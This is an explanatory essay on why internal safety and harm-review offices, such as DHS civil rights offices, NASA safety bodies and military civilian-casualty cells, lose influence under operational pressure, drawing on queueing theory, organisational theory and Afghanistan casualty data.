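# Why internal safety and harm-review units decline under operational tempo, and how some survive

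## What harm-review units do and how they lose influence

A harm-review unit is an office whose job is to foresee, assess or investigate harm from its own organisation's operations. Armies have civilian-harm cells, which record and assess the civilian deaths and injuries their own side causes and try to reduce them. Online platforms have trust-and-safety teams, which write and enforce rules against abuse and assess the risks of new products to users. Space agencies have safety offices, banks have risk departments, and some AI companies have teams that test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. Unlike a regulator or a court, such a unit must get its staff, money and information from the organisation it checks. Many of these units shrink, close or lose influence when the pace of work rises, though a few stay influential for decades.

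A unit can review an action beforehand, as when a lawyer or analyst examines a planned strike or product launch and advises for or against it. It can also monitor an operation under way or investigate it afterwards. Review beforehand faces the most pressure for speed, because each day it takes may delay the operation. A later investigation doesn't delay the operation, but it comes too late for the people harmed and helps others only if somebody acts on the findings.

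Two offices in the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs American immigration enforcement, did all of this work between them. *Denouncing Into the Void* (Isacson, Cuéllar Torres and Horan, 2026) describes both. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties ("the civil rights office") advised on policy before the department acted. It also processed about 3,000 complaints a year and investigated a minority of them. The Office of the Immigration Detention Ombudsman ("the detention ombudsman") inspected detention centres while they were running and received about 11,000 complaints a year. In early 2025 the two offices had about 260 of the department's roughly 240,000 employees.

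Operational tempo is the rate at which an organisation must act or ship. The US military often measures it in flying hours for aircraft, steaming days for ships and miles for tanks. Another measure is strikes per day. American forces struck more than 11,000 targets in the first 29 days of the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. That is about 380 a day. A single team working around the clock to review every target in turn would have had just under four minutes for each.

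In a company, the equivalent is the number of products or model releases per quarter. If a safety team needs three weeks to test each release, four releases a year take twelve weeks of its time. A release every fortnight would require 78 weeks of testing a year, so the company would have to hire more testers, shorten the tests or ship some releases untested.

### Structural features

A structural feature is a lasting property of a unit's position in the organisation, rather than a trait of its staff or leaders. Six could plausibly affect whether a unit keeps its influence: its reporting line, a protected budget, stop authority, access to information, a legal basis, and an outside body that receives its findings.

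A unit's reporting line runs to whoever oversees it and sets its pay, budget and promotions. In May 2025 the acting head of the DHS civil rights office, Troup Hemenway, was also the department's principal deputy chief of staff, according to *Reported*, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's dated record of changes at the offices. Hemenway was therefore part of the leadership whose operations the office existed to check.

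A budget is protected if the managers under review cannot cut it or spend it on something else. Congress created the post of civil rights officer in 2002 without specifying a staff or budget for it. Even when a budget is protected from managers, the legislature can still cut it. Federal News Network (2026) reported on an appropriations bill that would cut the detention ombudsman's budget from $28.6 million to zero. Mark Amodei, the Republican chair of the responsible House panel, defended the cut, saying the office's leaders and staff "fundamentally opposed" the mission of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports migrants.

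Stop authority is the formal power to halt or delay an operation or release, not just advise on it. Neither DHS office had it. If an agency rejected a recommendation from the civil rights office, or accepted it and changed nothing, the office could do little more. Margo Schlanger, who once led the office, calls this "influence without authority".

Access to information means a unit can see plans, records and people without the consent of those it is checking. The detention ombudsman had strong access because it could visit facilities unannounced. Isacson and colleagues still recommend giving the oversight offices something like subpoena power, so that enforcement agencies would have to answer their questions quickly.

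A unit's legal basis may be a statute, a company charter or only a manager's memo. Being created by statute gave the two DHS offices limited protection. In March 2025 the department sent nearly all their staff notices announcing the offices' "dissolution". Only Congress can abolish an office it has created by law, and after advocacy groups sued, officials denied in court that they had sought abolition. They kept the offices but removed most of the staff. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) documented a similar decline in the Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme (CHMR), which lost staff and funding while the statutes behind it remained in force.

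The outside body may be a legislature, a regulator, a court or the public, but reporting to it is of little use to a unit that no longer has the staff to write the reports. Both DHS offices had to send Congress regular reports with figures on complaints, investigations and outcomes. The reports were chronically late even before the cuts, and by March 2026 the detention ombudsman had not produced an annual report for two years.

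Banks and many other firms combine several of these features in a scheme called the three lines of defence. Operating teams are the first line and own the risks they create. A separate risk or compliance function, the second line, advises and challenges them. Internal audit, the third, checks both and reports to the board. Most harm-review units resemble the second line. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's standard-setting body, revised the scheme in 2020 and dropped the word "defence", which it thought too narrow for auditors who also advise and look ahead. In the IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board gains some independence but remains part of management. Only internal audit is independent of management, because it is accountable to the board, has "unfettered access to people, resources, and data", and is free from interference.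 Even internal audit gives assurance and advice and does not halt operations. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), which applies the scheme to AI developers, found that audit teams at big technology companies often neglected AI's risks to society and that medium-sized research labs usually had no internal audit.

### Forms of decline

Units lose influence in several ways, and closure is only the most visible.

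- Closure: the organisation shuts the unit. DHS did this to the detention ombudsman in May 2026, as Michigan Public's *DHS blames funding lapse for shutdown of internal detention oversight* (2026) recounts.
- Loss of staff or money: the unit stays open with less. The detention ombudsman had gone from 118 people to five by December 2025.
- Bypass: managers route decisions around a unit that still exists, for instance by classing a strike as self-defence so that it skips the slower review. Something close to this happened at DHS, where the offices stopped opening investigations for complainants who had left ICE custody, so that deporting a person could be enough to prevent one.
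- Absorption: the organisation dissolves the unit and gives its tasks to the teams it used to check. OpenAI did something similar in 2024, when it dissolved its Superalignment team and spread the work across other research groups.
- Survival in name only: the unit keeps its title or legal basis but has lost the staff, access or influence to do its job. In December 2025 the DHS civil rights office had two full-time employees below its leadership, plus 25 to 30 contractors, and by the following February it had issued no recommendation memos since the firings.

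One unit can lose influence in several of these ways, one after another. The detention ombudsman first lost its staff, existed largely in name for a year, and then closed.

Absorption is the hardest form to judge because its defenders, who call it embedding or integration, sometimes have a good case. A reviewer who sits with an operating team hears of plans earlier and understands them better. Even Isacson and colleagues, severe critics of the DHS cuts, want specialised oversight staff embedded in the enforcement agencies, alongside stronger central offices. Much depends on whether the embedded reviewer still answers to an independent office or relies on the head of the team under review for promotion.

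### Why survival and effect need separate measures

A unit's survival is fairly easy to observe from budgets, staff lists and organisation charts, but it is a poor guide to the unit's effect. Before the DHS civil rights office was cut, about 70 percent of the complaints it received went into a database for trend analysis, with no investigation. The Kino Border Initiative, a migrant shelter and advocacy group in Nogales, Mexico, submitted 72 complaints between 2020 and 2022. The office put 28 of them in the database and stopped communicating about another 28. The cuts then reduced the share of complaints that the office investigated directly from a historical 20 percent to 3 percent, according to court records that The Guardian reviewed and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises.

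One sign that a harm-review unit has an effect is a changed decision. After the Kino Border Initiative complained that authorities were deporting patients from a Tucson hospital without adequate medical papers, the civil rights office investigated for years and made five recommendations. DHS accepted four of them in July 2024, and advocates used the new rules to challenge bad practice. Yet in May 2025 Border Patrol discharged a woman after surgery with no information about the procedure, her medication or her follow-up care, and the department closed the resulting complaint without an investigation. A count of accepted recommendations would not capture such failures in practice. Counts of planned steps completed have a similar weakness, since they measure progress in building a programme rather than what it achieves.

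Reduced harm is the most important outcome and the hardest to attribute to a review unit. Deaths in US immigration custody reached a fiscal-year record in 2026, after the cuts. DHS officials say the rise reflects the larger number of people in custody. A death rate per detainee would adjust for that number, but detainees' health, the length of detention and the quality of the facilities may also have changed. Similarly, civilian deaths in war can rise because an army strikes more targets, strikes them less carefully, or both.

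The errors a unit finds are easier to count, but the number depends on how hard anyone looks. The detention ombudsman received 12,664 complaints in fiscal year 2023 and 280 in the nine months after the March 2025 firings, a fall of about 97 percent at an annual rate. Nobody involved takes this as a sign that conditions improved. Ronald Sartini, the official running what was left of the office, testified that complaints fell mainly because caseworkers were no longer present in detention centres. DHS had also taken down the notices explaining how to complain.

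Activity counts can also overstate a unit's work. Sartini cited 22 completed inspections as evidence that a handful of employees could cover some 220 facilities. Lawyers for former staff replied that the office had announced each visit days ahead, and that one or two employees had carried them out without the medical and environmental experts who used to take part. Former staff of the civil rights office said that some agents behaved better because they did not want the paperwork of an investigation. If that is right, part of the office's value lay in preventing misconduct, which no count of its activity captures.

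### Traps in the evidence

Failures leave more evidence than successes, because a fatal accident leads to an inquiry, sworn testimony and a published report, while a launch that a safety office rightly delayed leaves little record. The record is therefore full of units that failed. If most of them lacked stop authority, that proves little unless we also know how many successful units lacked it. Witnesses often have a stake as well. At DHS, the detailed accounts come largely from dismissed staff, groups whose complaints the offices handled, and a department defending itself in court. Staff numbers and dates from sworn testimony deserve more weight than either side's view of the offices' worth.

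Organisations also tend to found harm-review units after scandals. A lawyer at the National Immigration Law Center told NPR that Congress set up the detention ombudsman in response to a "systematic record of abuse", and Just Security, a law and policy forum, traces the Pentagon's CHMR programme to press reports of botched airstrikes. This can bias comparisons both ways. Organisations with such a unit may look worse than those without one because the harm prompted the unit. But a unit founded in an exceptionally bad year may get credit for an improvement that would have happened anyway as conditions returned to normal.

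The last difficulty is telling the effect of tempo from that of a leader's policy. DHS gave speed as its reason for the 2025 cuts. CBS News' *DHS gutting offices that offer civil rights and immigration liaison services* quotes its spokesperson calling the offices "internal adversaries that slow down operations". But the same administration had chosen the tempo by launching a mass deportation campaign, and it ordered the cuts two months after taking office, so it might have made them at any pace of work. The two causes are easier to separate where the people running the operations want to keep the unit. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that senior US commanders wanted to keep CHMR before the Defense Secretary cut it.

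The sequence of events is better evidence than official explanations of whether a leader's decision or operational tempo weakened a unit. When the detention ombudsman's office closed in 2026, DHS said Congress had shut it by withholding funds, but Michigan Public noted that the act Congress passed did not order the closure. A leader's decision usually has a date and an order behind it. Tempo alone would likely weaken a unit more slowly, as the workload grows while the staff does not, reviews get shorter, and exceptions first made for emergencies become routine.

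## Theories of why checking gives way to speed

Researchers have proposed several ways a fast pace of work can weaken checking without anyone ordering it. Some theories are about workload, others are about how people judge risk after a run of successes, and according to one, many checking offices may have been weak from the start. Most come from studies of factories, ships and spacecraft, so applying them to harm-review units takes some inference.

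### Overload and delay

When cases arrive faster, delay can grow far more than the workload does. Suppose a harm-review unit can review 10 cases a day. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the mean time a case spends in the unit, from arrival to decision:

mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are measured in cases per day, so the answer is in days. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that one team takes one case at a time in order of arrival, that nobody withdraws a case, and that the queue has had time to settle.

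| Arrivals per day | Share of time the team is busy | Mean time in the system | Mean number of cases in the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | half a day | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |
| 12 | always | no stable average | grows by 2 a day |

When arrivals rise from 8 to 9.9 a day, the workload grows by less than a quarter, but the delay becomes twenty times as long. This happens because random arrivals come in bunches, and the team can't use an idle morning to review cases that arrive in the afternoon. A team with spare capacity clears a bunch quickly, but a team with almost none is still working through one bunch when the next arrives.

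When 12 cases arrive each day, the unit never catches up. After 30 days about 60 cases are waiting, and a new one must wait about six days. To bring the mean delay back to half a day, managers could add enough staff to handle 14 cases a day, cut each review from 48 minutes to about 34 (assuming an eight-hour day), or let a third of the cases skip review. They could also slow the operation to 8 cases a day, but a unit without stop authority can only request a slowdown.

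Delays in a real queue can be shorter than the table suggests. If every review took the same time, the mean delay at 9.5 arrivals a day would be about one day instead of two. At 9.9 arrivals, a queue that started empty would take years to build up to the ten-day average, so a brief surge causes less delay than that. But if a unit can handle 10 cases a day and receives 12, its backlog still grows.

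A more serious weakness of the formula is that it treats capacity as fixed, whereas people under pressure work late or hurry. *From cognitive overload to institutional escalation*, a paper on patient safety, proposes that clinicians can keep compensating after demand exceeds what they can mentally handle. If reviewers do the same, the backlog will look manageable for some time after the quality of review has begun to fall.

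In this example, the unit must be idle a fifth of the time to keep the delay at half a day. That spare capacity is hard to defend because it can look like overstaffing to whoever sets the budget.

### Trading thoroughness for efficiency

In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argues that people can't maximise both efficiency and thoroughness at once, and that they give up thoroughness when demand for output is high. ETTO stands for "efficiency-thoroughness trade-off". Efficiency here means reaching a goal with as little time and effort as possible, and thoroughness means going ahead only when one is confident that the conditions are right and the action will have no unwanted side effects.

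People save time on checking by using rules of thumb that usually work. They assume that something needs no check because it looks fine or is normally fine, or that someone else has checked it already or will check it later. These last two assumptions matter most for a harm-review unit. An operating team may check a plan less carefully because it knows the unit will see it, while the unit assumes that the team has verified the basic facts. The two checks together can then catch fewer problems than one careful check would.

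If this account is right, we should expect reviews to become less thorough before a backlog appears, and reviewers to start by dropping the steps that seldom change a decision. Reviews should become thorough again when the pressure eases, unless the shortcuts have become habits by then.

The principle fits almost any outcome. Everyone who works to a deadline leaves something unchecked, so an investigator can always find an omission after an accident and call it a trade-off. To test the principle, researchers would have to measure thoroughness before an accident, for instance by recording the minutes spent on each case or how often reviewers asked for more information. Speed and thoroughness also do not always conflict, because a better database or checklist can make a review both faster and more thorough.

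### Drift towards the boundary

Individual shortcuts can add up to a change in how a whole organisation works. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The organisation fails economically if it crosses the first, and the workload becomes unacceptable if it crosses the second. Crossing the third, the boundary of acceptable performance, can cause an accident.

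Managers demand efficiency to avoid economic failure, and workers look for easier methods to avoid overload. Both tend to bring the organisation closer to the safety boundary. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random jostling of gas molecules. Because people can readily notice savings in cost and effort, the variations don't cancel out, and practice migrates toward those savings.

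An organisation may not notice when one of its defences lapses, because hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence and the others still prevent an accident. Each team's safety margin therefore depends on what other teams have done to their own defences. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, cargo, passengers and scheduling had each tried to be cost-effective in their own area, and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

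A harm-review unit is one such defence. If an army skips the review of one strike, or a company skips one product assessment, usually nothing visible goes wrong, and the saved time is obvious at once. A unit can also push away from the boundary, as Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could. He called this pressure a "counter gradient" and thought it worked only while it was continuous. If the model is right, a unit's influence will fade when its leaders stop pressing, even if nobody decides to weaken it, and will fade faster as pressure for output increases.

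Rasmussen also doubted that wider safety margins would last, because people adapt to them and use them up. He thought it was better to make the boundary visible to the people working near it and give them practice in handling it.

But people rarely know where the boundary lies until somebody crosses it. *Going Solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) calls the model "descriptive rather than normative". *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) explains why drift is hard to measure in software. Many useful signals are shares of a total, such as the share of effort that goes to each task, and ordinary monitoring can fail to distinguish a safe trade-off from growing risk. The software also changes so often that a monitoring model may be out of date before a rare failure occurs.

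Harm review has the same problem, because a unit that spends less of its time on reviews before an operation and more on investigations afterwards could be drifting or responding sensibly to what it has learned. Many organisations also work under cost pressure for decades without a disaster, so the pressure towards the boundary cannot be the only force. Without a measure taken in advance, people may call a decline "drift" only because they know how it ended.

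### The capability trap

Drift explains why people take shortcuts, but not why they keep taking them when the results get worse. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, offer an explanation based on more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, semiconductors, oil and telecommunications. They treat the output of a process as the hours people work multiplied by the capability of the process, meaning what each hour produces. Capability grows when people spend time on maintenance, training and removing the causes of defects, and it decays when they stop. The trap then closes in four steps:

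1. Output falls short of a target, and managers press people to work harder.
2. Once people have no more hours to give, they take time from maintenance and improvement.
3. Output rises at once, because capability has not yet decayed.
4. Capability slowly erodes, output falls short again, and managers apply more pressure.

Cutting training and upkeep to make time for casework is tempting because output rises immediately, while the loss of capability builds over months. Suppose a reviewer works 40 hours a week, spends eight of them on the training and upkeep needed to maintain speed, and completes one case in each of the other 32. Dropping the training and upkeep raises output by a quarter, to 40 cases in the first week. If capability then decays by 5 percent a month, output falls to about 31 cases a week after five months and keeps falling.

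Managers also tend to overestimate how much pressure increases effort. Repenning and Sterman imagine a manager who needs six more productive hours a week from each worker. Under pressure, workers find two hours by cutting breaks and other idle time, and four by skipping training and improvement. The manager credits all six hours to greater effort, overestimating the true effect threefold. When output falls months later, the manager naturally concludes that the workers have slacked off again.

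Rewards make this worse. The paper's title quotes an engineer at a car company. Firms in the study promoted people who rescued troubled projects, and those people then tended to favour others like themselves. A harm-review unit is at a disadvantage in such a culture because everyone can see the delays it causes, but few can identify the harm it prevented.

The trap can operate at two levels. An organisation may move people from its review unit into operations, or reviewers may themselves give up training, trend analysis and follow-up to close more cases. Either way, activity should rise before quality falls. During recovery, reviewers who put hours back into training should complete fewer cases at first, and their work should improve only later. A manager who expects quick results may therefore abandon a reform that is working. Researchers have also found the pattern outside industry. An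 analysis published by MIT PSAS, a safety research group, describes how a capability trap, driven by shortages of resources and personnel, affected sailors' well-being during ship overhauls.

However, if short-term pressure always led into the trap, far more organisations would collapse. *Making the Numbers*, a management study of short-termism, calls this the "Puzzle of Only Occasional Disaster" in its subtitle. One plausible explanation is that an organisation can cut upkeep for a few weeks and recover only if its capability starts above some threshold. A surge in operational tempo would then do lasting damage mainly to units that were already short of capability, but the theory doesn't predict where the threshold lies.

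The trap could also be harder to notice in harm review than in manufacturing. A factory that neglects its machines eventually produces less, and its managers have to respond. An army can keep striking targets, and a company can keep releasing products, while their reviews get steadily worse, so managers who watch output may not see the decline.

### Normalisation of deviance

Reviewers can also hold every meeting and sign off on schedule, yet approve risks they would once have rejected. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance after studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which followed the failure of rubber O-ring seals in a booster rocket.

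Vaughan's research on NASA began as a study of misconduct, as she recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004). The official inquiry had suggested that managers under schedule pressure broke safety rules. In the thirteenth month of her research, Vaughan found that the supposed violations had complied with NASA's rules. For example, waiving a launch constraint, which sounded to outsiders like ignoring a danger, meant completing an extra review and recording a formal exception.

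Vaughan then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. The same sequence recurred. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as erosion of a seal, and officially acknowledged it. They reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it returned safely, the damage they had accepted became a precedent for the next decision. Each step was small and rested on engineering analysis. The engineers who opposed the final launch had produced the earlier assessments.

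Vaughan's explanation combines three conditions. In the "production of culture", repeated decisions led engineers and managers to share a belief that the damage was acceptable. A "culture of production" made compromises between cost, schedule and safety seem a normal part of engineering. "Structural secrecy" kept those responsible for oversight from seeing how serious the problem was, without anyone having to conceal it. Day-long arguments and thick packages of charts at the lowest level of review were cut to two pages and ten minutes at the top level.

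Oversight staff could do little to correct this. According to Vaughan's *System Effects*, NASA's internal safety organisation depended on the agency for funding and authority and could not run its own tests to challenge the engineers' assessments. Tempo added to the difficulty. A booster manager told Vaughan that as the launch rate rose, "We were just getting buried under all this stuff", meaning the procedures required before each flight.

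The theory predicts that a unit will become less effective even as it keeps its staff and status. Its standards should slip most during a long run of operations without visible harm, especially if it relies on the operating team for its evidence. The threat of punishment should do little to prevent this, as Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, because people who believe they are following the rules don't expect a penalty.

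The sociologist Peter Meiksins found Vaughan's account mostly persuasive but objected to its central inference. In *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision* (1997), he argues that Vaughan too often treats rule-following as proof that nobody did wrong, although people can also use rules as cover. Vaughan had relatively limited access to events inside Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters. Its engineers may have been more worried than the records show, and the company may have hesitated to raise a problem with its customer.

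The disagreement affects what a review unit needs. If people have stopped seeing a danger, the unit needs outsiders and independent data. If they see it and keep quiet, the unit needs protection from retaliation and perhaps the authority to stop operations. Vaughan also found the phrase "acceptable risk" in the charts for other shuttle components throughout the programme. Engineers on an experimental vehicle must accept some anomalies to fly at all, but the theory gives no rule for telling in advance which will prove fatal.

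### Formal structures and symbolic compliance

Drift, the capability trap and normalisation all describe the decline of checking that once worked. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), give a reason to doubt that it ever did. They argue that organisations often adopt offices, titles and procedures because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. The new structure brings legitimacy, and with it money and support, but it may also obstruct daily work. The organisation can resolve this conflict by decoupling, which means keeping the structure on paper while working differently in practice. It then avoids close inspection of results, because inspection would expose the gap.

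Lauren Edelman applied a similar idea to law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), a study of how American employers responded to civil rights legislation. The law banned discrimination but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Many created equal-opportunity offices and written policies as visible signs of good faith. This symbolic compliance can satisfy regulators and courts whether or not it changes who is hired or promoted, and over time the offices and policies help define what counts as compliance.

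NASA's response to Challenger partly fits the pattern. The inquiry called for a safety office with direct authority over all the agency's safety bodies. NASA created the office without that authority, and the safety staff at its centres still got their funding from the activities they oversaw, as Vaughan notes.

Decoupling predicts different timing. A unit that exists mainly for show should lack money, access or authority from its first day, whether operations are slow or fast. Its prominence should follow outside attention, rising after a scandal and fading once the public loses interest. It should keep its title after losing whatever influence it had, because closing it would damage the organization's legitimacy and keeping it takes few resources. Decoupling would therefore explain survival in name only better than overload does.

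Symbolic structures can become real, however. An organisation that hires a safety officer to impress outsiders may get someone who takes the job seriously, and journalists or courts can hold it to its published policies. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes an American primary school where a new principal ended the decoupling by enforcing accountability rules that teachers had long been free to ignore. Poor results also do not prove that a unit was created for show, because a sincere effort that later ran out of staff may look the same from outside unless records survive of its original powers and budget.

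### A simulation of NASA's independent technical authority

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, and a computer model can simulate how they would interact. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA introduced an independent technical authority to improve safety decisions. Its senior engineers, called technical warrant holders, had a budget and reporting line separate from those of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. They relied on "trusted agents", engineers who did safety work alongside their normal project duties.

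NASA asked a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to help plan an assessment of the new arrangement. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, describe the model they built. System dynamics represents an organisation as quantities that build up or drain away, such as staff experience or the backlog of launches, and as feedback loops between them. The full model had nine connected parts, covering among other things the launch rate, safety budgets, staff skills, ageing shuttles and the authority itself. Four loops do much of the work:

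- Launch pressure: success in meeting the launch target raises expectations, which increases the pressure to launch more often, until the programme reaches its limits.
- Complacency: when engineers fix problems and flights succeed, safety looks like a solved problem and managers move resources elsewhere. Accidents may take years to follow, so the cuts appear harmless and invite further cuts.
- Credibility: an effective authority gains prestige and attracts excellent engineers, who make it more effective. A failing one loses them.
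- Overload: when incidents increase, staff at first investigate faster and keep up. Past a certain point they cut corners, their remedies work less well, and more incidents follow.

In the overload loop, unlike the simple queueing example, poor reviews can create more work. In the NASA model, a hasty investigation leaves the cause of a problem in place, so the problem can return as a new case.

The researchers ran the model 200 times, randomly varying the authority's settings by up to 30 percent either way. The authority succeeded in more than 75 percent of the runs. Its effectiveness rose quickly, slipped somewhat as complacency set in, and then stabilised, and risk stayed low for a long time. Even then, one typical run had a serious incident or accident around month 850, about 70 years in, when ageing equipment had created problems that were hard to remove.

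In the remaining runs, the authority's effectiveness rose and then collapsed. Accidents brought new money for safety, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to use it well. Overwhelmed staff issued large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttle flying. Waivers were a poor early warning because their buildup became noticeable only once risk was already rising fast. The number of open investigations responded sooner. The researchers also suggested watching whether the authority could still recruit outstanding people, since employees are well aware of which posts carry prestige.

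A simulation of this kind shows what follows from a set of assumptions. Under these assumptions, two units with the same design and only moderate differences in resources or support could end up in opposite conditions without anyone setting out to destroy either, and help could come too late. The 75 percent success figure for NASA's authority depends on the range of settings and the structure of the model, so it doesn't establish the authority's actual chance of success.

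The results also cannot confirm that complacency or lost credibility has these effects in real organisations, because the researchers built both into the model. They drew on NASA's plan for the authority and their own experience of the agency. They then tested whether each part of the model behaved as one would rationally expect, which is a weaker test than comparing the model with the histories of real safety units. The researchers said the warning signs still needed evaluation on the real system. The authority's own programme paid for part of the work, though the findings were unflattering.

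### The case against separate checkers

The theories so far treat the decline of checking as a loss, but some of the same researchers give reasons to think that a separate checker can do damage. Rasmussen observed that regulators often needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules, too long for fast-changing technology, and had begun to set general objectives and leave the details to companies. Safety then becomes one criterion among several in ordinary operating decisions, which according to Rasmussen makes "the traditional, separate safety organisation obsolete". Under this approach, the people who know the work decide how to do it safely and remain responsible for the result.

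Separate checkers can also slow learning by giving people a reason to hide problems. One company that Repenning and Sterman studied introduced staged reviews and compulsory project-management software. Another appointed "compliance managers" whose only job was to enforce a new development process. Engineers who still had the same deadlines worked around these controls. At one firm, they called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each engineer hid defects, hoping that someone else's would come to light first. As a result, the firms discovered serious design problems later.

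A related argument about ritual comes from research on health care. *Know Your Client and Know Your Team*, a nursing study, warns of a "trap of overregulation", in which rules leave so little room for judgement that staff break them more often. *Visualizing healthcare system variability and resilience* similarly links the pressure for efficiency to more control systems and less flexibility in daily work. If so, added checks could be a result of high tempo as well as a defence against it. These arguments concern how rules affect work, and do not compare harm with and without a separate checker.

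Even a competent checker can hinder operations. Dulac and colleagues listed four ways in which NASA's authority could fail: it could approve unsafe decisions, make good decisions that had too little effect on the shuttle, forbid things that were safe, or take too long to decide. The last two would erode the support it needed to survive. An operating manager who complains about a slow or overcautious review unit may therefore be right, and a unit that ignores such complaints may hasten its own decline.

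These objections are strongest against checkers who add forms and meetings while deadlines stay the same. The compliance managers enforced a process that senior management wanted, and the engineers still had to meet senior management's deadlines. An independent unit that could postpone a deadline would give engineers less reason to conceal a defect.

Rasmussen's alternative asks operating managers to weigh safety correctly in their daily decisions, but in the Zeebrugge case the danger arose from the combination of different departments' choices. People in each department lacked the information to weigh it, so someone had to look across departments. Reviewers embedded in the operating teams would face the same deadlines as everyone else there. Dulac and colleagues saw this risk in the trusted agents, the engineers who supplied much of the warrant holders' information but lacked their protection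 from schedule pressure.

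## Military civilian-casualty cells, 2008 to 2021

On 22 August 2008 an American gunship attacked the Afghan village of Azizabad. Coalition officials first reported no civilian deaths, then five. UN investigators found convincing evidence of about 90, and a later US investigation found 33. Troops had no clear point of contact for reporting civilian deaths, so headquarters often commented on an incident before it had the facts.

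General David McKiernan, who led the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan, created the Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell. It began with two people and a spreadsheet that listed coalition operations, the units involved and anyone reported killed. When an allegation arrived, officials could check whether coalition troops had been nearby and had fired. Larry Lewis, a military analyst who later studied the cell, has said that it started as a public relations exercise to protect the coalition's reputation.

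The cell gained influence during some of the busiest years of the war, and its successor shrank after most of the troops had left. A high operational tempo therefore doesn't always weaken a harm-review unit.

### From counting deaths to changing tactics

A July 2008 order, issued a month before Azizabad, required units to send an initial report of any alleged civilian harm within two hours. McKiernan's successor, General Stanley McChrystal, tightened the rules in 2009. For disputed cases, headquarters had to assemble a team of operations specialists, lawyers and medical staff within 24 hours. The team could question the troops, watch strike footage and collect evidence at the scene, but victims often complained that nobody had interviewed them.

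The records had gaps. A 2010 briefing slide on the effects of civilian casualties counted only women and children and omitted civilian men. Every Casualty's *How civilian casualties were “tracked” in Afghanistan*, a summary of a study by the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict, notes that casualties caused by special operations forces and clandestine agencies were particularly hard to account for. The cell also worked mainly for ISAF's leaders. In 2010, UNAMA, the UN mission in Afghanistan, was still asking ISAF for a body to report publicly on every incident.

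By late 2009 the cell had enough data to look for trends, and some were unexpected. Between 2008 and 2010, military convoys killed or injured 199 civilians in road accidents. Soldiers killed or injured another 388 in "escalation of force" incidents, in which they fire at someone who approaches a checkpoint or convoy and does not respond to warnings. In a teaching case for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Lecolle, Sathyanarayanan and Volle-Marvaldi reproduce an account that traces two orders to the cell's figures, one in August 2009 for soldiers to drive safely and one in March 2010 for commanders to explore every other feasible option before raiding a home at night.

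The best-known restriction probably owed less to the cell. In July 2009, months before the cell could analyse trends, McChrystal issued a tactical directive (a commander's instruction on how troops may use force). It barred air and artillery strikes on residential compounds except in self-defence or other narrow circumstances. He had already concluded that the coalition was losing the population's support because of civilian deaths. The cell later helped refine the policy and show commanders whether troops were following it.

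ISAF expanded the cell into the Civilian Casualty Mitigation Team in 2011. The team, led by a colonel, studied particular weapons and types of operation. A working group discussed the findings and sent recommendations to a board chaired by ISAF's deputy commander. These recommendations could lead to new orders, and the team then monitored whether units complied. General John Allen, who took command that year, regularly read the figures and sometimes sent whole units back for retraining.

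The team had no authority of its own to stop operations, and no statute protected it. It had influence because it reported to commanders who wanted its data for military reasons. Radha Iyengar, an economist working with ISAF, found that after coalition forces caused civilian casualties, attacks on the coalition rose for 14 weeks. Officers used such figures to persuade sceptical soldiers that restraint would make them safer. The tracking cell had begun as a way to answer critics, much as the theory of symbolic structures would predict, but it gained a real function once commanders saw civilian deaths as an obstacle to winning.

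### What happened to civilian deaths

The figures below come from *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm* (Kolenda, Reid and colleagues, 2016), which draws its death counts from UN data. The first column covers all pro-government forces, including the Afghan army and police. The third counts flights on which an aircraft released at least one weapon.

| Year | Civilians killed by pro-government forces | Civilians killed from the air | Flights releasing weapons | Such flights per civilian killed from the air |
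|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 828 | 552 | – | – |
| 2009 | 596 | 359 | 2,050 | 5.7 |
| 2010 | 440 | 171 | 2,517 | 14.7 |
| 2011 | 410 | 187 | 2,678 | 14.3 |
| 2012 | 316 | 126 | 1,975 | 15.7 |
| 2013 | 341 | 118 | 1,407 | 11.9 |
| 2014 | – | 104 | 1,136 | 10.9 |

The clearest improvement came between 2009 and 2010. Civilian deaths from airstrikes fell by more than half even though aircraft released weapons on 23 percent more flights, so a slower pace of bombing cannot explain the drop. From 2010 to 2014, deaths fell by another 39 percent, but the number of flights releasing weapons fell by 55 percent. This later decline came from bombing less often, as each of these flights had become somewhat more dangerous to civilians.

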